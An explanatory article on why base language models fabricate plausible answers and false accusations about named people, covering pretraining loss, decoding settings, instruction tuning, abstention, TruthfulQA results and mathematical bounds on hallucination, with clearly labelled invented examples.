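# Why base language models fabricate accusations and plausible answers

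## Base models, assistants and two ways of declining

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A base model is one that has completed only the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. Further training turns most base models into assistants, which answer requests in a conversation. When a question is about something absent from the training data, a base model still tends to give a specific, plausible answer. The literature usually calls this "hallucination", but a plainer word is fabrication, meaning a statement with no basis in fact. Fabrications can be especially damaging when the question is whether a named person has been accused of something.

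Orlen Vasquith is an invented councillor. Given the question "Has anyone ever accused Orlen Vasquith of misconduct?", a base model might continue, "Yes. In 2014 two former employees accused Vasquith of diverting money from a housing fund. He denied the charge, and the council closed its inquiry the following year." An assistant might reply, "I have no information about a councillor of that name." Both replies are invented examples. The first has the date, denial and outcome that a reader expects in a news report, but all of it is false. The second is better, even though it contains no information about Vasquith.

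### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for most of them. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname like Vasquith would probably split into several. For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

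Pretraining adjusts those probabilities. At each position in the training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The measure of error, the loss, is the average over all positions of

−log p(next token | preceding text)

Suppose the training text contains "denied the charge." After "denied", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, then "charge" 0.25, then the full stop 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.51, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, the loss, is 0.86. If the model had given "charge" only 0.01, that term would have been 4.61 and the loss 1.94. Over trillions of tokens, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. The largest *K2-Horizon* model had a loss of about 0.9 for much of its pretraining. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is customary,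 the model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 0.4 (a geometric mean).

The formula has no term for truth. *K2-Horizon* openly accepts this for machine-written training text, most of which goes unchecked. Nobody compares the mathematical solutions with reference answers or runs the generated code. The paper argues that an error such as 2+2=5 is one bad label in a document with thousands of good ones. That seems a sensible trade for learning notation and technique. But the loss measures only how well the model fits the text, so the model lowers its loss by reproducing a falsehood that many pages repeat and gains nothing from a truth that no page contains.

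### Sampling and greedy decoding

To generate text, the program picks one token, appends it, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The two basic ways to pick a token are sampling, which draws one at random according to the computed probabilities, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one.

Suppose that after "accused Vasquith of", the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "fraud", 0.15 to "bribery" and smaller amounts to many other tokens. Greedy decoding produces "fraud" on every run, while sampling produces it on about three runs in ten. A charge that changes from run to run is a warning sign, but one that stays the same under greedy decoding deserves no more trust, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even when its probability is low.

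Most users get something in between. A setting called temperature favors the more probable tokens when it is below 1. At 0.6, "fraud" goes from twice as likely as "bribery" to about three times as likely. Another setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold and discards the others. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, ran Qwen3-4B, a small assistant, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the values its developers recommend for step-by-step reasoning. If top-p discards the token that would open "I do not know", the model cannot produce it. How often a model declines to answer therefore depends partly on how the experimenter samples its text.

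### What instruction tuning and the chat template add

A base model given only a question may not answer it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example "What's the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, because the training data contains lists of that kind. Putting "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it makes an answer the likely continuation. The story about Vasquith likewise depends on a setting where an answer comes next, perhaps an interview or a page of questions and answers.

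Instruction tuning makes the answering role the default. Understanding AI describes an early version, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI first trained the base model on chat sessions that people had written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then 40 contractors ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the kinds of replies they preferred more probable. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. Reinforcement learning scores a whole reply at once. This is a large change for the Vasquith question because "I have no information" can now score higher than a fluent invention, although the invention can still score higher if the scoring favors full answers.

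Current practice is more elaborate. *K2-Horizon* used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, including one for following instructions and declining questions it could not answer. It then merged their weights and finished with another round of supervised fine-tuning.

The chat template separates the user's words from the model's. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the template for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, a second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. The model receives one continuous run of tokens, so to the model a conversation is a document format like any other. Some base models handle this format better than others. When given a template made for its assistant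 version, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, and Kissane and colleagues had to alter the markers. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well with Qwen's template.

### Abstaining and refusing

A model declines when it does not give the answer asked for, either by abstaining or by refusing. It abstains when the answer is unknown or the question has no answer, as in "I have no information about a councillor of that name," and it refuses when the request counts as harmful, as in "I can't help with breaking into a house."

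Much of the literature uses one word for both. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Bingbing Wen and colleagues, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes harm-based refusal under it. It lists five ways in which a model can express it:

- a statement that it cannot assist
- a rejection of the question's premise
- several perspectives with no preference among them
- a cautious answer with a disclaimer
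- no concrete answer, for lack of knowledge or certainty

A reader who asks about Vasquith needs to know if the model has no information. A bare "I cannot assist with that" leaves open whether the model lacks information or is withholding something damaging.

Itai and colleagues test two causes of declining separately: missing knowledge and harm. They used a large model to write pairs of questions that share a template and differ in one slot. For missing knowledge, a question such as "Who wrote the novel…?" ends once with a real title and once with an invented one. For harm, a request for a tutorial names either a harmless task or a harmful one. On 128 test pairs of each kind, Qwen3-4B, a small assistant, declined every harmful request but did less well on the invented names, which shows that a model can refuse harmful requests reliably without reliably declining questions it can't answer.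 Adding a suitable vector to the model's internal activity made it decline more of the questions about invented names. The vectors found for missing knowledge and for harm had a cosine similarity of only about 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But the two are not completely separate. In one example, subtracting the harm vector led the model to name a non-existent actress in the role of a non-existent film character.

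Conversely, a model could learn to say "I don't know" without learning to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a weapon, because developers teach abstaining with material unrelated to harm. *K2-Horizon*, for example, starts from factual questions drawn from public sources. If an answer depends on an unstated date, product version or record, a language model replaces it with a label meaning "I don't know". The team then collects four attempts at each question from a model and keeps only those that are fully correct or that abstain.

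The question about Vasquith asks for a public fact. If it had named a politician with a well-documented conviction, the right response would have been to report the conviction, so there is no harmful request for refusal training to catch. An assistant might still refuse because accusations are a sensitive subject, but that would suppress true stories as well as prevent the invented one. An invented accusation is therefore mainly a failure to abstain. The exception is when a request openly asks for a smear against a named person, which an assistant should refuse. Google's Gemma made a false accusation against a US senator in 2025, which shows that instruction tuning does not guarantee abstention.

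### Why "base model" is no longer a clean category

Many models from 2025 and 2026 no longer fit the assumption used so far, that pretraining text consists of what people wrote for other people and that chat training comes afterwards.

Much of the pretraining text is now machine-written. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens used to pretrain four of the *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean-centred model, reports that up to 64% of the data in the later phases of pretraining was synthetic. A data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI. The supplier's methods included rewriting web pages as pairs of questions and answers, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

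Instruction data now appear earlier in training too. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that instruction-following and question–answer material is increasingly common in the stage between bulk pretraining and post-training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in the later stages of that model's pretraining. The *K2-Horizon* team went further and turned chatbot conversations into 32.2 million ordinary pretraining documents, totaling 79.5 billion tokens. An OpenAI model had written most of the answers, and the subjects include safety. The team varied the format so that no one layout would dominate. Role labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" appear in 43% of the conversations, and others are presented as interviews or screenplays. Instruction data of all kinds made up 4.1% of the tokens in the very large mix on which the team based its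 final recipe.

The effect is visible on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model averaged 89.9 before any post-training, the same score as the fully post-trained Qwen3.5 9B, whose base version scored 80.4. The K2-Horizon team warns that its intermediate checkpoints have an advantage over other developers' base models and a disadvantage against finished assistants. Comparing a recent base model with the assistant made from it may understate what assistant training does, because the base model has already had some of that training.

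Declining is harder to trace to the training data. Kissane and colleagues found that three base models refused about half of a set of harmful requests. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts can't explain all of these refusals, because one of the models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text that predates ChatGPT and refused about as often as the other two. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its assistant version gave long moral explanations. Chatbot text in the training data may explain the polish of later refusals.

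The new data could make a model more likely to abstain if it includes transcripts of a careful assistant, which contain examples of "I don't know", or less likely if it consists of questions generated from pages that hold the answers. The developers of SYNTH, a fully synthetic training set built mostly from Wikipedia articles, explain in *It's All Training* (2026) that a corpus in which every question has a confident answer teaches a model always to answer. They therefore made 20% of the examples in SYNTH's main question-answering part end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Their largest model abstained on 67% of subjects outside its source articles, compared with 7% for a web-trained assistant, although the assistant had probably met many more of those subjects in training. The same problem should arise with web pages rewritten as questions and answers, unless developers add unanswerable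 questions. SYNTH also merges all the stages of training into one, so its models never pass through a base stage.

Some developers still publish the older kind of model on purpose. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announcement says that most "base" releases "have some instruction data baked in". The company therefore offers researchers TrueBase, a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Even TrueBase is not purely a model of human writing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes much the same mixture of sources in every phase of pretraining, so the rewritten question-and-answer pages were probably included from the start.

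## How continuing a text turns a question into an accusation

Even a base model with no instruction data in its training gives a probability to every token that could follow a question. Take the prompt (the text the model receives) "Q: Has Senator Ilsa Corrowin been accused of misconduct? A:". There is no such senator, so the training data contains nothing about her. The labels "Q:" and "A:" still make an answer the likely continuation, and some answers are likelier than others. These probabilities for the start of the answer are invented:

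| Start of the answer | Probability | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.45 | an accusation |
| "In", as in "In 2016" | 0.20 | the story of an accusation |
| "No" | 0.28 | a denial |
| "I", as in "I don't know" | 0.02 | an admission of ignorance |
| anything else | 0.05 | another question, a change of subject |

If every answer starting with "In" describes an accusation, "Yes" and "In" together give accusations a probability of 0.65, or about two runs in three. Any one detailed story is still very unlikely. Suppose that after "Yes" the year 2016 has a probability of 0.08, a former aide as the accuser 0.15, misuse of campaign money as the charge 0.12 and a particular newspaper as the source 0.10. The whole story then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.08 × 0.15 × 0.12 × 0.10, or about 1 in 15,000. The 0.65 is spread over thousands of different stories, and a reader sees only one, with a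 specific year and newspaper. Searching the training data for its source would probably be a waste of time, because the model can generate the story even if no page contains it.

The decoding settings change these odds. Greedy decoding always produces "Yes". Itai and colleagues used temperature 0.6 followed by top-p 0.95, which raises the probability of an accusation to about 0.74. These settings also remove "I don't know" if each row of the table stands for a single token.

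### From "Yes" to a news report

Once the answer begins with "Yes", the model predicts what usually follows a question about misconduct answered that way. It still has to fill in the year, the accuser, the charge and the source, and each choice narrows the next. If the accuser is a former aide, harassment becomes a more likely charge than insider trading. If the charge is misuse of money, an ethics inquiry is likely to follow. The details fit together because the model predicts each one from those before it. A reader can't distinguish this consistency from that of a true report, whose details fit together because they describe the same events.

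*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a sillier example. Suppose a model continues "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to sample "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must then predict what else an author who believed in sentient rutabagas would write. The rest of the text reads as if its author held that belief all along, even though the model did not start out with it.

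*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot stores no object. It generates each yes or no to fit the earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The accuser in the Corrowin story could change from run to run in the same way.

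*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested how much an answer depends on its opening word, using two assistants, ChatGPT and GPT-4. One set of 500 questions asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no. Two other sets concerned prime numbers and connecting flights. Across the three sets, over 95% of answers began with "Yes" or "No", and when the answer was wrong, a false justification followed. GPT-4, for instance, said that John P. Hale, a New Hampshire senator, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it correctly named Bowdoin as Hale's college. In such separate checks, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

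Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt eliminated the errors on the senator questions, which is good evidence that the early "Yes" caused many of them, at least in those assistants. But GPT-4 had learned where Hale studied and could use that fact once it stated it before the verdict. No such fact exists for Corrowin, and a model that wrote out its reasoning first could invent the reasoning too.

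An answer can also go wrong after a good start. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines wrong answers from models that had given the right answer a substantial probability. In one example, an early token determines that the answer concerns Britain, a later token determines the name "Nicola", and the words between follow from the grammar. In about 80% of these failures, the most probable first token of the answer fit the right answer, and the error came in a later token. An accusation could similarly begin with a real senator and a real committee, and then state the wrong charge.

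Two studies of mostly instruction-tuned models measured how a model's confidence changes as it writes. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used answers and summaries from four chat models in which annotators had marked every unsupported passage. They measured how well the model's uncertainty at each token separated unsupported tokens from supported ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage, though it varied widely between responses, and only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. If the same holds for the Corrowin story, the model's uncertainty is high when it starts the accuser's name, but by the end of the sentence its probabilities look much like those for a true report.

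Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked each claim in whole responses. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested this way, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Because harder topics could produce this pattern on their own, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison within responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. Another experiment used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the probabilities only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications, so the first fabrication seems to be a cause of the second.

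The paper's title makes larger models sound worse than they are. On one test, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response, and the rate rose by a relative 14%, to about 72%, by the end. The 32-billion-parameter model began at 11% and rose by a relative 153%, to about 28%. The larger model was still far more accurate at the end, but its opening was a less reliable guide to the rest of the response. This matters to a reader who checks the first sentence of a report and trusts the remainder.

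The model invents quotations and links the same way it invents the year and the charge. A news report about an accusation usually quotes somebody and names its sources, so a continuation in that style does too. Web addresses are especially easy to imitate because they follow a regular pattern of a newspaper's domain, a date and a few words from a headline. The model can produce every part even if no such page exists, and the basic decoding loop doesn't open the link. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes false reports of crimes with made-up quotations from made-up articles attributed to reputable newspapers.

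The invented charge tends to fit the person's field. Henderson and colleagues expect a base model asked about an intellectual property scholar to invent misconduct in that field. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 falsely reported that a court had found Lemley, who writes on trade secrets, liable for misappropriating them. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes fabrications in general to learned associations between pieces of text. For example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. A false premise in the prompt strengthens such associations, so loaded wording is worth testing separately.

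### Why "Yes" is a likely start

Most politicians never face a public accusation of misconduct, so a probability of 0.65 looks far too high. It probably reflects a selection effect in the model's training text, since people seldom publish the question "Has this senator been accused of misconduct?" unless something prompted it.

Imagine 10,000 politicians, of whom 300 have faced a public accusation. Somebody publishes the question, with an answer, about 60% of those 300 and about 1% of the other 9,700. That makes 180 accused politicians and 97 others, so

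P(accused | someone published the question) = 180 / (180 + 97) ≈ 0.65

Only 3% of the politicians faced an accusation, but 65% of those in the question-and-answer pages did. These figures are invented, and chosen to match the earlier 0.65. Politicians with more pages also have more weight in training. If each of the 180 accused politicians had twenty question-and-answer pages and each of the 97 others had one, 3,600 of the 3,697 pages, or 97%, would contain a "Yes".

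This is an inference from how people write, not a measurement. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that a base model's most likely response to "What was Person A accused of?" may be an explanation of an accusation. They don't count pages, but somebody could search an open training corpus for such questions and record the answers. Accusations might turn out to be less common among the answers than the example suggests, because fact-checkers often publish a rumor in order to answer it with "No".

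If the inference is right, the model's "Yes" may be a fair prediction about published pages but a bad one about the person typing the question. An employer checking a job applicant or a voter looking up a candidate may suspect nothing, but the model receives the same words as it would from someone who suspected wrongdoing.

### Why "I don't know" is rare

A similar filter removes admissions of ignorance. Suppose a thousand people read a question on a forum and five of them know the answer. Those five may reply, but hardly any of the others will write that they don't know. The page that enters the training data then shows a question followed by five answers, with little or no trace of the other 995 readers. Encyclopedias and newspapers filter even more strictly, since a writer who can't find out about a subject normally drops it. "I don't know" is common enough in novels and interviews, but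 there it mostly concerns a character's feelings or a witness's memory. This too is an inference, though it fits the reason SYNTH's developers gave for adding refusals and hedges to their training set.

Pretraining penalizes a model that produces admissions of ignorance more often than they appear in its training text. Suppose the table of first tokens gives the true frequencies in text of this kind. A model that matches them has an average loss of 1.27 on the first token. A second model, built to produce such admissions more often, gives "I" a probability of 0.50 and reduces the other probabilities in proportion, which raises the loss to 1.86. The second model is better to ask about Corrowin, but pretraining would push its probabilities back toward those of the first.

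### Imitating an author, or guessing

One way to understand this is that a base model infers the kind of document and author from the text so far, then continues in the same manner. Andreas tested this idea on a small scale. He generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed all of them, even those that contradicted each other. He then trained a small language model on the documents without labeling the authors. The model produced documents consistent with each kind of author in roughly equal shares. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. Setting that state to the average for one kind of author made the model write that author's statements 89% of the time.

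Large models do something similar with real writers. A journalist at Understanding AI took an article published after the release of Llama 3.1 405B and gave 143 words of it to the base version of the model, which identified the writer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the view to assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete an explanation this is.

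For the Corrowin prompt, the implied author is someone who answers questions about politicians and knows the answers. The model can imitate that person's tone and format, but it has no information about Corrowin, so its answer sounds expert without being based on knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues note that people say false things because they believe them, because they want to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. They argue that only the last reason applies directly to a chatbot built on a language model.

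A weakness of this view is that it can explain nearly any output after the fact, because some author might have written almost anything. It becomes testable when we use it to predict that changing the apparent author will change the answer.

The writer Scott Alexander instead calls fabrications "shameless guesses", in an article summarized in *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog. He argues that training rewards correct answers and does not penalize incorrect ones, as in an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that errors would arise even from error-free training data.

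Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disputed the exam comparison. One commenter pointed out that a model does not pick an answer during pretraining, and that its loss depends on the probability it gave to the real next token. That seems right. If the model in the table meets a page where the answer is "No", its loss on that token is −log 0.28, or 1.27, compared with 0.80 for a "Yes", so pretraining does penalize wrong predictions. The model guesses only later, at decoding. The exam comparison fits the training of assistants better, because a complete answer can receive a score there.

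"Guess" is still a good word for what the reader gets, as long as it doesn't suggest someone who knows they are guessing. Several commenters preferred "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. The imitation and guessing views are compatible, since imitation explains the confident news style and guessing explains the choice of 2016 and a former aide.

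### TruthfulQA and the changing author

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence on imitation. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. They counted "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

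The best combination of model and prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. With the standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 was truthful on 37% of questions and the largest on 20%. One question asked whether Ted Cruz, a US senator, has a secret identity. The three smaller versions answered harmlessly. The largest replied that he is the Zodiac Killer. This false claim is a long-running internet joke, which the model had apparently learned without learning that it was a joke.

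The team designed the questions to be hard for GPT-3, testing 437 of them on the largest version and dropping those it consistently got right. But larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, even though the team hadn't used them to select questions. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This supports the explanation that the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

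These scores are out of date. By early 2022, outside teams had tested newer models, including InstructGPT and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, and found them more truthful than the original GPT-3. Among the largest of the newer models, truthfulness rose with size again, though the best, WebGPT, still scored well below humans. In Chakrabarti's much later tests, larger models also began their responses with fewer unsupported claims. A high TruthfulQA score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2021 and a recent model may well have been trained on them and their answers.

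Repeating a joke is also a different failure from inventing the Corrowin story, because many pages linked Cruz to the Zodiac Killer, while no page mentions Corrowin. A larger training set could make a model more likely to repeat such a joke but, since it covers more people, less likely to invent a story like the one about Corrowin.

The part of *TruthfulQA* that bears most directly on Corrowin is a comparison of prompts, all given to the same GPT-3 with the same weights:

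| Prompt before the question | Truthful answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Six trivia questions with answers (standard) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| A professor with instructions to be careful | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The imitation view predicts this. The professor's instructions were to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Compared with the standard prompt, they raised the share of truthful answers by almost 38 percentage points, but the share that was both truthful and informative rose by only about three. Nearly all the gain came from answers with little or no information, which would be the right result for Corrowin. So a base model can decline to answer, at least when the prompt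 describes an author who does.

### Denials, famous names and small changes

Base models imitate news reports, but the many denials in those reports mostly don't protect people like Corrowin. "She denied the allegation" appears in reports that have already described an allegation, so when a model imitates them, the accusation comes before the denial. In the worked example, a denial is a likely ending to the story that begins with "Yes", and it makes the invented story look balanced.

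An answer that opens with "No" is not rare, at 0.28, and would usually be correct for a real but obscure senator, because most politicians face no accusation. But the model would still have no information about that person, so a tester who counted every "No" as a success would credit the model with knowledge it lacks. For Corrowin, even "No" wrongly implies that she exists.

What the model has learned about a name must also affect the odds of an accusation, since the wording of the question alone would give every politician the same odds. Henderson and colleagues observe that models can answer accurately about people who appear often in the training data, and cite Richard Nixon, whom ChatGPT correctly linked to the destruction of evidence. A well-documented politician with a clean record may likewise get a correct "No", perhaps because profiles mention the clean record or because fact-checkers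 have dismissed a rumor. The less the model has learned about a person, the more its answer depends on the general pattern of such questions, so obscure people should be most at risk of false accusations. However, the false accusations that Henderson and colleagues cite came from ChatGPT, and they did not test their account of base models experimentally.

Small changes to the prompt also matter. If "Statement from the office of Senator Corrowin:" precedes the answer, a denial becomes the natural opening. Any measured rate of false accusations from a base model therefore applies only to the prompt used. Including an example of declining to answer is not enough to prevent made-up answers. The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes a question about the square root of a banana, with the answer "I have no comment". With that prompt, GPT-3 still gave an informative answer, true or false, to almost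 98% of the questions.

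## Mathematical results on why base models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, shows mathematically that if a base model fits its training text well, it will make some false statements even when every sentence in that text is true. The paper also derives a minimum rate for these false statements. Cleaner training text therefore might not stop base models from inventing accusations, even if they do so because they imitate what people publish.

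A proof that base models guess has to account for models that never make errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training documents word for word. But both predict new text poorly, so the theorem has to connect a model's errors with how well it fits the text.

### Turning a text generator into a classifier

The question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?", which uses one of the paper's example names, has two sets of plausible replies. The valid replies, V, are the right date and "I don't know". The errors, E, are the other 364 dates. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it gives a reply from E, averaged over all questions.

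The paper then introduces a different task, Is-It-Valid, in which a program receives a question with a reply and must label the reply as valid or an error. Half of the test cases come from the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every wrong date equally likely. The share of cases the program mislabels is called err_iiv.

Any language model can do this task, because it gives a probability to every reply. The rule is to label a reply valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%, which is close to the probability each date would get from a model with no information. The main theorem relates the two error rates:

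err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here c is a question, and the middle term is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any question. For birthdays it is 2/364, or 0.0055. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

The bound can be very close to the model's real error rate. If "I don't know" is excluded and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, all of these probabilities are below the threshold, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true dates, which makes err_iiv 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726. If the model has instead learned the date and gives it a probability of 0.99, the classifier makes no mistakes. The bound then falls below zero and gives no information.

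The factor of 2 comes from what each kind of classifier mistake implies about the generator. If the classifier accepts a wrong date, the model gives that date a probability above 1/364, while the date makes up only half of 1/364 of the test cases. The model therefore fabricates at least twice as often as the classifier makes this mistake. If the classifier rejects a true date, the model has given a low probability to something that real documents contain. A calibrated model produces low-probability replies about as often as real documents contain them, and nearly all of those it produces are false, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

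### Why the pretraining loss leads to calibration

Let A be the set of replies to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

where p̂(A) is the share of the model's own output that falls in A and p(A) is the share of real text that does. If these replies make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of real text, δ is 0.10 and the model is overconfident.

Pretraining tends to remove such a gap. If we multiply the probability of every reply in A by a number s and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. In the example the derivative is +0.10, so reducing s slightly below 1 would lower the loss. The best value of s, about 0.64, lowers it by about 0.02 per reply. A model that is miscalibrated in this way has therefore not reached a minimum of the loss, as long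 as it is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every possible reply equal probability also has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that calibration depends on how statements are grouped. If they all form one group, even a model with a constant probability counts as calibrated, while with finer groups the model's probabilities must be closer to the true probability of each statement. The theorem covers more models because its calibration condition is weak. Real base models often meet it, as GPT-4's base version did on a multiple-choice test.

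A model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the bound because its δ is large. Suppose the training text answers 95% of birthday questions and contains "I don't know" for the other 5%. The model's δ is then 0.95, and twice its err_iiv is also 0.95, so the two terms cancel and the bound permits an error rate of zero. But the model's loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to all the dates in the text. Even a smaller excess of "I don't know" raises the loss, as with the model that gave "I" a probability of 0.50 in the Corrowin example.

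### The singleton bound

The bound is informative only when classification has to fail, as it does for what the paper calls arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A person's name gives no information about their birthday, so no rule learned from other people's birthdays helps. The paper models each question about such a fact as having one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of all other questions.

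If the training text never gives Holdner's birthday, the finished model would be the same whatever the date was, so the proof can treat the date as if someone picked it after training ended. The classifier then does no better than chance on her birthday. Its error rate is one half on average, and doubling that gives 1. Over all questions, the model's error rate must therefore be at least about as large as the share of answers that concern people whose birthdays the training text never gives.

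That share is hard to observe directly because it concerns missing text, but it can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. In a random sample, the fraction of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an item removed at random from the sample would be new to someone who had seen only the rest if it appeared just once. Statisticians now call the unseen share the missing mass.

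Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They proved that the rate of false statements is at least the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. Their result covered text generated without any prompt and left out "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. With a probability of at least 99%,

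err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N. If 20 million out of 100 million birthday examples concern people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 0.20. The table works out the bound for this rate and three sizes of training set.

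| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.0146 | 0.18 − δ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.0055 | 0.903 | −0.71 − δ |

With 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the error rate, which can't be below zero. At this singleton rate, the bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples. Pretraining data as a whole is far larger than that, but if the theorem is applied to a single subject, only the examples on that subject count. There might well be fewer than 330,000 published questions and answers about misconduct by politicians.

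For large training sets, the bound is close to the best possible. The paper describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 0.20 in the first row of the table.

The calibrated model in the proof perfectly remembers the facts it has seen once, so the theorem does not predict errors on them. These facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the text. The 20% is an average over all questions, including many about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly. The errors all fall on people whose birthdays the text never gives, and nearly every date the model produces for them is wrong.

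### "I don't know" as a valid answer

In their earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because the training data contains no such retractions. The 2025 paper includes admissions of ignorance in its mathematical model. For each question c, the training text gives the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c. Both responses count as valid, so abstaining is never an error under the theorem.

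A model that matches the text therefore abstains about as often as the text does. Even when it has no information about a person, the calibrated model in the proof abstains with probability 1 − α_c and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. If "I don't know" makes up 2% of the text's answers, as in the Corrowin example, this model gives a false date 97.7% of the time. If it made up half of the answers, the model would still give a false date about half the time. The theorem does not explain why "I don't know" is rare in published text, since α_c is one of its assumptions.

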